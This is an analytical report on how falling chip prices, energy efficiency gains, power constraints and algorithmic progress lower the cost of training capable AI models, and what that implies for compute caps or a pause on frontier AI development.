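A dollar buys more computing each year, mainly because manufacturers bring out better chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. The group divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by their total cost in constant dollars. It included 24 chip models, most of them from Nvidia, AMD and Google. Its dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), still gave that rate in November.

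Nearly all of the growth came in one jump. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. Older chips hardly got cheaper. The H100, the standard AI chip before Blackwell, cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Twelve quarters with one big jump are a weak basis for predicting the next ten years, but a longer comparison supports the figure. Nvidia's GB300, which came out in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, or again about 49 percent growth a year over nine years.

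Other estimates are lower. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses a rate of 38 percent a year, based on older GPUs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers whole clusters of chips. Between 2019 and early 2025, the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought about 32 percent more performance each year. These costs include servers and networking, which Epoch AI leaves out. The gap between 32 and 49 percent is small over one year, but over ten years the first rate gives a 16-fold gain and the second a 54-fold gain.

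### Operations per watt

Energy efficiency improves at a similar pace. The best machine learning chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year (Rahman, 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). Pilz and colleagues found that whole data centres improved by 34 percent a year, so the power needed for a fixed level of performance fell by about 25 percent a year. Almost all of this came from new chips. Better cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5 percent a year, because data centres already wasted little energy on either.

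The leading clusters still need more power every year, because companies have added chips faster than the chips have become efficient:

| What grew | Factor per year | 90% interval | Period and coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, chips only | 1.49 | 1.36–1.66 | 2023–2025, 24 chips weighted by spending | Epoch AI |
| Performance per watt, data centre | 1.34 | 1.25–1.43 | 2019–early 2025, leading clusters | Pilz and colleagues |
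| Number of chips in a leading cluster | 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 | same | Pilz and colleagues |
| Performance of a leading cluster | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 | same | Pilz and colleagues |
| Power needed by a leading cluster | 2.0 | 1.6–2.2 | same | Pilz and colleagues |
| Hardware cost of a leading cluster | 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 | same | Pilz and colleagues |

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and that their figure for a cluster's cost may be wrong by a factor of three. If these errors stay about the same from year to year, they affect the growth rates less than the figures for single clusters.

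### Where the gains come from

Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the growth in performance mainly to fitting more transistors on each chip and designing chips specially for AI, with an extra gain from new number formats. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so designers can devote much of the chip to multiplication and include fewer of the control circuits that a general-purpose processor needs.

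Those formats store each number in fewer bits. Since 2019, developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and partly to 8. The savings are large because, in a simple design, multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as many transistors as multiplying 4-bit ones, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers, so a chip that handles twice as many numbers of half the length scores no higher. A developer who can train with shorter numbers therefore gains more than 49 percent a year. This extra gain can't last long, because at 4 bits there is little left to cut.

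Moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, over 30 times as much as a whole 16-bit calculation. Manufacturers therefore put stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, beside the processor. According to a headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor limited the production of AI chips in 2025, rather than the processors themselves.

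### Why an operation has several prices

Published price trends mostly use purchase prices and peak speeds. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings, and Epoch AI counts only the chip, not the server around it. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to procure them. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 gives 2.3 times as much. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit margin, and an outsider could not have bought Google's chips at Google's cost.

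No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because the chips spend some of the time waiting for data and for each other. Pilz and colleagues assume that a run achieves 40 percent of the peak.

The rental price of a chip includes electricity, the building and the owner's profit, and it changes with demand. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates of training costs were about twice as high when based on cloud rental prices instead of the costs of owning the hardware. Even for the same chip in the same week, the rental price depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a mid-October price of $2.74 from an index of actual deals, while providers were advertising the same chip at a median of $3.53.

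A developer who can rent chips faces a much lower barrier than one who has to buy them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. The final training run used up only about $40 million of hardware value and electricity, because the chips could still be used for other work afterwards.

### The electricity for one large run

Cottier and colleagues calculate the energy cost of a training run by multiplying

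$$\text{price per kWh} \times \text{rated power of a chip} \times \text{share of it used} \times \text{overhead} \times \text{chip-hours}$$

where the overhead covers cooling and power conversion. They added the costs of staff, hardware and energy for four models, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4. Electricity came to between 2 and 6 percent of the cost of developing each one. Without staff, the average frontier model in their data spent 44 percent on AI chips, 29 percent on the rest of the servers and 17 percent on the network, leaving about a tenth for electricity.

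These figures stop at 2023, but a rough calculation for a newer run gives a similar result. Carrying out $10^{26}$ operations on H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling. At that rate, the run would draw about 44 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes. The electricity would cost $8.4 million at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is between 4 and 5 percent of the roughly $190 million it would cost to rent the chips at October's price of $2.74 an hour.

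The cost of electricity is hardly a barrier. Doubling its price would add less than 5 percent to the cost of renting the hardware. Supplying 44 megawatts is harder, and drawing that much power makes the run easier to notice, but efficiency gains reduce this requirement too. If efficiency improves by 34 percent a year, the same run would need about 10 megawatts after five years and 2.4 after ten, even without better training methods. Buying the hardware would cost about $1 billion at Colossus's prices, but only $19 million to $64 million after ten years, depending on which of the two price trends holds.

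### Why power can be scarce when it is cheap

A company can outbid others for electricity, but paying more won't get it a new power line or gas turbine next month. It may need generating capacity, a grid connection, transformers and permits, each with its own queue. Its chips lose value while it waits. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, a $7 billion cluster like Colossus would lose $1.9 billion in value over an idle year, while a year of electricity for it would cost about $210 million. Such a company would willingly pay several times the usual price for power, so it is limited by how soon the power arrives.

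If the trends had continued, the leading cluster of 2030 would have had two million chips and needed 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues thought companies could probably find the chips and the money, and expected power to become the main limit. They also described how a company can get around this limit by splitting one training run between several sites. Google reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

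So far, power has not held back the largest site. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated from early 2025 that the leading cluster in June 2026 would have the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. In November 2026, the largest data centre Epoch AI knew of, Colossus 2, had the equivalent of 1.5 million, although the two sources may count equivalents slightly differently. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

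A run of $10^{26}$ operations avoids most of this trouble. It needs 44 megawatts, about as much as the American government's Frontier supercomputer needed in 2022, and many existing data centres could supply that. Scarce power is an obstacle for companies that want to build something larger than anyone has built before, but it affects someone repeating an old result mainly by raising the rent on chips that already have power.

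### Whether rents raised the barrier in 2026

If chips became scarce enough, the barrier could rise without any law. Epoch AI's series ends before 2026, but rental prices from that year give some idea of whether this has begun. Renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data cited in the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The price for a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from just under $5 an hour to between $5.50 and $5.80.

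The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found larger increases, though reports of its data disagree. Rents had risen since January by 160 percent for the H200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Another Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143 and 54 percent. In Asianet Newsable's report, 143 percent is the most by which any chip's rent exceeded the level expected after normal ageing, so the Russian article may have mixed up the two measures. Both report that rents rose even for the six-year-old A100, although chips normally lose value every year.

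For a developer who rents H100s, the price of an operation rose by between a third and a half, whereas the long-term trend would predict a fall. But the number of operations needed for the same capability fell at the same time. Even if it fell at Barnett's lowest rate, a factor of 3 a year, a developer who pays 1.5 times as much per operation would pay half as much for the same model after a year.

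H200 rents came much closer to cancelling out that progress. But the H200 has essentially the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, so a developer could do the same calculations on the cheaper H100. The H200's higher rent probably reflects demand for running large models, which take up a lot of memory. Similarly, old V100 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory now sell for about $200 more than those with less memory, because they can still run some medium-sized models.

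Better methods may have caused part of the rise in rents. *Какая амортизация GPU?* suggests that efficient models get more work out of an old chip, which makes an hour on it worth more. In that case, rents are rising even though a given capability costs less.

These prices also fluctuate too much to show a trend. In the first quarter of 2026, H100 and B200 rental prices fell to about 23 percent below their January level, and they began to recover only in April and May. The shortage had not ended by late November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for the B200 on 28 November, but this is an "implied" price and can't be compared with Silicon Data's figures to calculate an increase.

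A shortage of memory is harder to avoid than a shortage of any one chip, because nearly all leading AI chips need the same kind of memory. It raises costs for frontier developers and for anyone trying to catch up. It also gives memory makers a strong reason to build more factories, and prices can fall again once those open. The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former head of India's central bank, argued in Mint that building data centres more slowly would make AI more expensive to use for a while but would let the supply of chips and memory catch up. That suits his aim of giving society time to adapt, but it could later make chips cheaper, which would make it harder to keep a given model expensive to train.

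### Texas and the queue for the grid

Texas is the clearest case of a government limiting data centres' access to electricity. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on connecting new data centres to the grid until state agencies had audited their use of power and water. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reported that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90 percent of the requests came from data centres. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texan grid, postponed its first joint study of these requests.

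Many of the projects in that queue were never going to be built. By September, ERCOT had conditionally put 204 projects with 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects with 302.2 gigawatts from the study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The chairman of the state's utility commission had said in June that a lot of the demand would not come to Texas. Requests for power are therefore a poor measure of how much computing the pause delayed.

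In September, Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centers, but the state began issuing them again in mid-November. The earlier pause on grid connections still seems to be in place. National Law Review found no notice lifting it as of 28 November, and ERCOT has until 10 December to report on the audit. CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says* reports that Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium once she takes office in January. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that she wants it to last until legislators pass new laws.

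These power limits slow the construction of new sites but do much less to raise the cost of a fixed capability. ERCOT stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more, and the run described above needs 44 megawatts. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centres may be delayed, but many other projects fall outside the order. Data centres already on the grid can keep operating as before, and companies can build in other states. The indirect effect could be larger, because if enough new sites open late, their owners will rent existing chips instead and small developers will have to bid against them. The rental data don't show how much of the rise in rents comes from power limits and how much from higher demand.

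Like Yudkowsky's ceiling on training runs, a power limit would have to fall over time to keep blocking the same training run. Improvements in chip efficiency alone would require lowering it by about 25 percent a year.

### How far present chip technology can go

Efficiency can't improve forever with the current kind of chip. Practically all processors use CMOS, a technology in which transistors represent ones and zeros by charging and discharging, and each change wastes some energy as heat. Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that an operation on 4-bit numbers could take. For the transistors alone, the number of operations per joule is

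$$\frac{1}{Q_S \times N_T}$$

where $Q_S$ is the heat from switching one transistor and $N_T$ is the number of transistors that switch during one operation. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for erasing one bit of information, and a transistor has to use perhaps 10 to 100 times as much to be reliable. The authors put $Q_S$ between $3 \times 10^{-20}$ and $10^{-18}$ joules and $N_T$ between 30 and 3,000. These ranges allow anything from $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations per joule.

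The wires between transistors set a tighter limit. A chip must charge a wire to send a signal along it, and the energy needed per centimetre hardly falls as components shrink. Better insulating materials could cut that energy by a factor of four at most. With wires and leaking current included, the central estimate of the limit is $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips.

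If energy efficiency improves by 34 percent a year, it would reach a limit 200 times higher in about 18 years, around 2041. If it doubles only every 2.7 years, the rate Ho and colleagues report for GPUs over the previous 15 years, it would get there in about 2044. Progress would probably slow well before that limit, since the last improvements are usually the hardest. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and it leaves out reversible circuits, which recover part of the energy they use but would require very different chips.

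Chips would reach the limit on energy efficiency too late for their power needs to keep dangerous AI hard to build. With chips 200 times as efficient, the 44-megawatt run would draw about 0.2 megawatts, as much as 180 homes. An inspector could not find it by looking for unusual power use. Chips could also keep getting cheaper after efficiency stopped improving, because manufacturers could go on lowering production costs.

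### Chip progress during a pause

If a pause cut demand for AI chips, the first effect would probably be lower prices. Companies that had stopped training would have spare chips, and rental prices would fall unless demand for running existing models made up the difference. Nvidia would also find it harder to keep its high margins. The chip scarcity of 2026 comes largely from the rush to build and use AI. A pause is meant to interrupt that rush, so it could also reduce the scarcity that helps keep dangerous AI hard to build.

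A pause would take longer to affect chip research. Computers became more efficient for decades before anyone bought chips for AI on a large scale. In the studies that Ho and colleagues cite, operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and about every 2.7 years after that. Other buyers paid for much of that progress, and they would keep buying chips during a pause. The estimate of 38 percent a year for GPU price-performance likewise uses data from before most of the recent spending on AI, and it lies within Epoch AI's range for 2023 to 2025.

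A pause would probably slow some chip development, as its defenders argue, because few customers outside AI need processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Nobody has measured how much of the current pace depends on AI revenue. A rough guess is that a long pause would return growth in performance per dollar to roughly the older rates of 32 to 38 percent a year. At those rates, the price of a given amount of computation would still fall by a factor of 16 to 25 in ten years, so lost demand alone would slow the decline in the computing cost of building dangerous AI but not stop it.

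## How fast software lowers the computing needed

Better chips explain part of the fall in training costs, probably less than half. The rest comes from algorithmic progress, the factor $a$ in the formula for the cost of a fixed capability. Most estimates of $a$ lie between 3 and 60 a year, and the difference compounds. If $a$ is 3, a run that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take about $4 \times 10^{23}$ in five years. If $a$ is 60, a single H100 will be able to reach the same capability in about five minutes. That is hard to believe, so either the high estimates measure something else or the rate can't last.

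### The threefold estimate

The first measurements came from image recognition. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI, in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, objected that such results depend on the accuracy target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods seem to matter little. If the target is hard, the old design might never reach it, and new methods then seem to account for nearly all the progress.

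For language models, the figure people quote most often is a factor of 3 a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The authors used data on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. $N$ is the number of internal values the model learns, $D$ is the amount of training text, and $E$ is the error that no model can avoid. The paper then assumes that better methods have the same effect as increasing $N$ and $D$ exponentially over time, and estimates the rate. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months.

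This method assumes that all developers are equally skilled at any given date, which is plainly wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by one of the researchers behind the estimate, acknowledges this and cites a calculation by Parker Whitfill of MIT that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64. The estimate also covers only pretraining, not the later training that teaches models to reason at length before they answer.

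### From loss to ability

People worry about what a model can do, not how well it predicts text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) on a single scale. They assumed that model $m$ scores

$$\sigma\left(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\right)$$

on benchmark $b$, where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with ability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. Fitting all the scores at once makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

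They then split each model's ability into a part that comes from compute, $F_m$, and a part that comes from everything else:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

Estimating $k$, which measures how much extra compute raises a model's ability, requires models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Three model families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each, and their average $k$ was 0.168. Among frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

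That result is based on only twelve models. Meta's first two families give factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, because added compute seems to raise ability less in that family, so better methods have to explain more of the overall progress. The authors are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range is 1 to 50. The central estimate rose to 9 when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones.

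According to one calculation, if training compute stopped growing, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units of ability a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). The most capable models have been improving by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A fixed cap on training compute that left research untouched might therefore prevent a little less than half of that progress.

### Catching up with a model that exists

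The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an AI ability falls after someone first reaches it. A barrier to building dangerous AI depends on something close to this rate.

Scher compared the estimated training compute of models released between 2023 and 2025 with their scores on an index that averages ten widely used benchmarks. At each level of the index, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier one and fitted a line through them. In the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. The average decline is about 60-fold a year when the levels he trusted more are given more weight. Taking other research into account, Scher believes the compute needed falls about 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold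 to 200-fold.

The separate lines range from a factor of 2 a year at one level to nearly 30,000 at another. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Anthropic used less because it was the more efficient developer, not because AI methods had improved that much in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and one other compute-heavy model lowers the weighted average to 44, but the median stays at 16.

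The Chinese developer Qwen released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests, but it writes much longer answers, which makes it more expensive to use. A critic in the online discussion thought Scher's rate was inflated because developers are shifting compute from training to use in this way and training newer models to do well on popular tests. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold by September 2026, compared with Scher's forecast of 20-fold.

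The two 2025 studies also differ in how they treat distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, whereas Scher included them because a developer who is catching up can use whatever already exists. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher model's abilities using 3 percent of the training compute.

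If a dangerous model already exists when a pause begins and outsiders can query it, they can distil from it, and Scher's rate is the relevant one. If nobody has trained such a model yet, there is nothing to distil from, and the computing needed should fall more slowly. One commenter on Scher's post similarly concluded that if cheap models depend on distillation, somebody still has to pay for the expensive one first.

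### Better data or better ideas

A rough guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The rate is hard to measure mainly because companies often keep their training compute secret and popular benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. The resulting small samples can produce absurd estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, which works out to an improvement of more than 200 million-fold a year.

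Tenfold yearly gains would also make the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs, so it is unclear what developers could have improved so much.

Better data probably explains a large part of the fall in computing needed. Earlier models learned from barely sorted web pages, while current ones learn from filtered text, exercises written by experts and training material generated by other models. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data, and a single supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Private collections of expert answers spread less easily than published methods, which anyone can copy, because rivals have to buy, steal or distil them.

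### Taking the innovations out again

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the gains by experiment. They trained small language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total factor of 21.7, but the old and new designs differed by only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for innovations they didn't test, the total stayed below 100, while the earlier statistical estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

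Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Until 2017, the standard design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, replaced it. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend holds up to the size of typical notable models in 2023, the Transformer is 352 times as efficient at that size. In 2022, researchers also corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more text, which multiplied efficiency at that size by another 3.7. All other improvements multiplied it by only 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year.

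Part of what looks like steady invention may be the growing benefit of two old ideas. If a company had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made its training runs larger, its advantage over LSTMs would have grown with every run, and this would have counted as continuing algorithmic progress in the usual statistics. In one calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of ever larger modern models rises by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but does not rise at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

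This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep dangerous AI hard to build. The computing needed to train a frontier model today already reflects the full advantage of the Transformer, so reducing it further requires something new. The result also suggests that software advances have helped small developers less than large ones. For a training run of $10^{16}$ operations, a tiny amount, they may have reduced the computing needed only 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over the same period.

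The evidence is thin, though. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The experiments could not rule out that better settings would have made LSTMs scale well too. The paper includes no experiments on data and covers nothing after 2023. According to Epoch AI, models also kept improving during a recent year in which training compute grew little, which scale can't explain.

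### What it costs to train GPT-2 again

People have since trained models equal to GPT-2, so the fall in cost can be measured without a statistical model. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a rental cost of about $43,000. Seven years later, in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy reported matching it in three hours on eight H100 chips, for $73. The cost fell 600-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. The record time for nanochat, Karpathy's program, has since dropped to 2.76 hours, which would cost about $66.

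Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the factor of 600 might be the product of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better data. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. But if hardware contributed a factor of about 6, software contributed about 100, or 1.9 a year.

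That is lower than any of the statistical estimates. GPT-2 was a small model, and nobody has a commercial reason to make it as cheap as possible, so larger models may well get cheaper faster. The test also favours nanochat a little because it covers knowledge and reasoning, and nanochat was trained on selected educational texts, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. Still, the comparison uses actual costs for the same ability at two dates, which gives some reason to doubt that rates of 20 or 60 hold for long.

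### How long until a billion-dollar model costs a million

If $h$ is the yearly gain in operations per dollar, the cost of a fixed capability falls $N$-fold in

$$\frac{\ln N}{\ln(h \cdot a)}$$

years. A fall from $1 billion to $1 million makes $N$ 1,000. With $h$ at a round 1.4, it takes 4.8 years if $a$ is 3, 3.2 years if it is 6, and 1.6 years if it is 60. If software stands still, it takes 20.5 years. The measured values of $h$ run from 1.32 for whole clusters to 1.49 for chips alone, and the table uses both.

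| Yearly software factor | Where it comes from | Years if $h$ = 1.32 | Years if $h$ = 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software stands still | 24.9 | 17.3 |
| 1.9 | GPT-2, without the hardware gain | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 3 | Estimate for 2012–2023 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 6 | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 20 | Scher's overall view | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 1.6 | 1.5 |

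The choice of $h$ changes little unless software progress is slow. With a software factor of 3 and a hardware factor of 1.49, the fall takes 4.6 years. Freezing chip prices would lengthen it to 6.3 years, and freezing software would lengthen it to 17.3. A government that wants the barrier to last therefore gains much more from slowing software research than from slowing chip progress, if it can slow both equally well.

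The formula counts only the final training run. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, and these don't become a thousand times cheaper in five years. But someone repeating a known result needs fewer experiments, since others have shown what works. The formula also assumes the developer knows the best current methods, which may be secret.

Multiplying growth in computing power by gains in software efficiency can count the same improvement twice. In Byrnes's example, a company buys more chips, but they spend more time waiting for each other, so the company can use only 40 percent of their peak speed instead of 60. Its engineers then get the figure back to 60 percent. They may regard this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider who has already counted all the new chips at 60 percent would be wrong to add it. Byrnes suspects that such double counting lies behind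 Amodei's 2025 guess that efficiency gains had reached about fourfold a year. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning methods since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, total less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year.

The most doubtful assumption is that both rates stay constant. All these estimates come from years when AI companies were hiring quickly and buying far more chips each year, and a pause would change that.

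### Research under a compute cap

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap on compute might slow new ideas as well as training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether caps could have prevented past progress. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates, from the original publications, how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

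Many important ideas took very little computing to develop. The experiments for the original Transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on a machine with eight GPUs from 2016, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently and a few short tests are enough to check whether they work.

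By Barnett's count, about half of the innovations would still have been possible if governments had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips probably don't slow it much in rival countries.

If the lost half of the innovations had mattered as much as the rest, a software factor of 3 would drop to about 1.7. At a hardware factor of 1.49, the fall from $1 billion to $1 million would then take 7.3 years instead of 4.6. But innovations differ greatly in importance, and any of these caps would have allowed the Transformer, by far the most valuable innovation in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues.

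The counts could be wrong in either direction. Published papers leave out failed attempts, and many ideas that look good in a small model are useless in a large one, so developers spend much more on finding out which ones to keep. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would use it more carefully, run their machines for longer and look for other kinds of ideas. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* thinks the first effect is much larger. The commenter argues that most of the clever ideas would not exist if compute had never become cheaper, because they came from a lot of trial and error that papers don't mention.

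The compute used to develop new ideas is also growing, by 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant number of operations. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take $10^{24}$ operations and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level would be 10 to 100 times below what frontier developers used in 2025, and Barnett thinks it might slow progress. A later cap might block more new ideas, but researchers would already have all the ideas developed before it.

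### If compute stops growing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect a slowdown in compute to have a much larger effect. In their model, the quality of algorithms $A$ improves according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is the compute that developers spend on experiments. A positive $\beta$ means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. When experiments grow at a steady rate, algorithms settle into steady growth too, at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Algorithmic progress is therefore a product of growing budgets. If the growth of compute halves, so does the growth of algorithms.

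The paper applies this to time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. Horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the paper's model, that slowdown alone delays AI that can complete month-long tasks by four years, from 2029 to 2033.

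The same model gives a rough estimate of a pause's effect. Compute doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, while algorithms improved by an estimated 3.5-fold a year, so the two grew at almost the same rate. If a pause froze research budgets, experiments would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, by 49 percent a year. Algorithmic progress would slow to a factor of about 1.5 a year, and the fall from $1 billion to $1 million would take between eight and nine years. If governments also froze the number of operations, progress would continue for a time but keep slowing.

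The calculation assumes that compute, not people, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. Their test results on two families of models fit the theory reasonably well, but the tests cover how ability rises with compute, not what happens to research when compute is scarce. No large group of AI researchers has yet worked for years under a strict compute cap, so Barnett's count and this model are both guesses about what would happen.

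### When AI does the research

If AI systems take over AI research, the number of researchers could grow very quickly while the number of chips does not. Whitfill and colleagues exclude the most extreme result, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. Other researchers describe that possibility with a number $r$, defined so that efficiency rises by a factor of $2^r$ when total research effort doubles. If $r$ is greater than 1, each improvement comes sooner than the last. Existing estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1.

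Epoch AI's newsletter author thinks those estimates contain two errors. They assume software progress of only threefold a year, which makes $r$ too low, and they attribute to researchers some gains that came from larger training runs, which makes it too high. The author leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute will prevent a runaway acceleration, but gives a roughly 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year.

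*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines an extreme case of the second error, in which a better algorithm helps only if the developer has enough training compute to use it. Automated researchers might immediately invent much better algorithms, but AI's abilities would improve only as companies built up the compute to run them. A ceiling on training runs would then also keep developers from using most of what the automated researchers discovered. The discoveries would still add to the overhang, because developers could use them as soon as governments lifted the ceiling.

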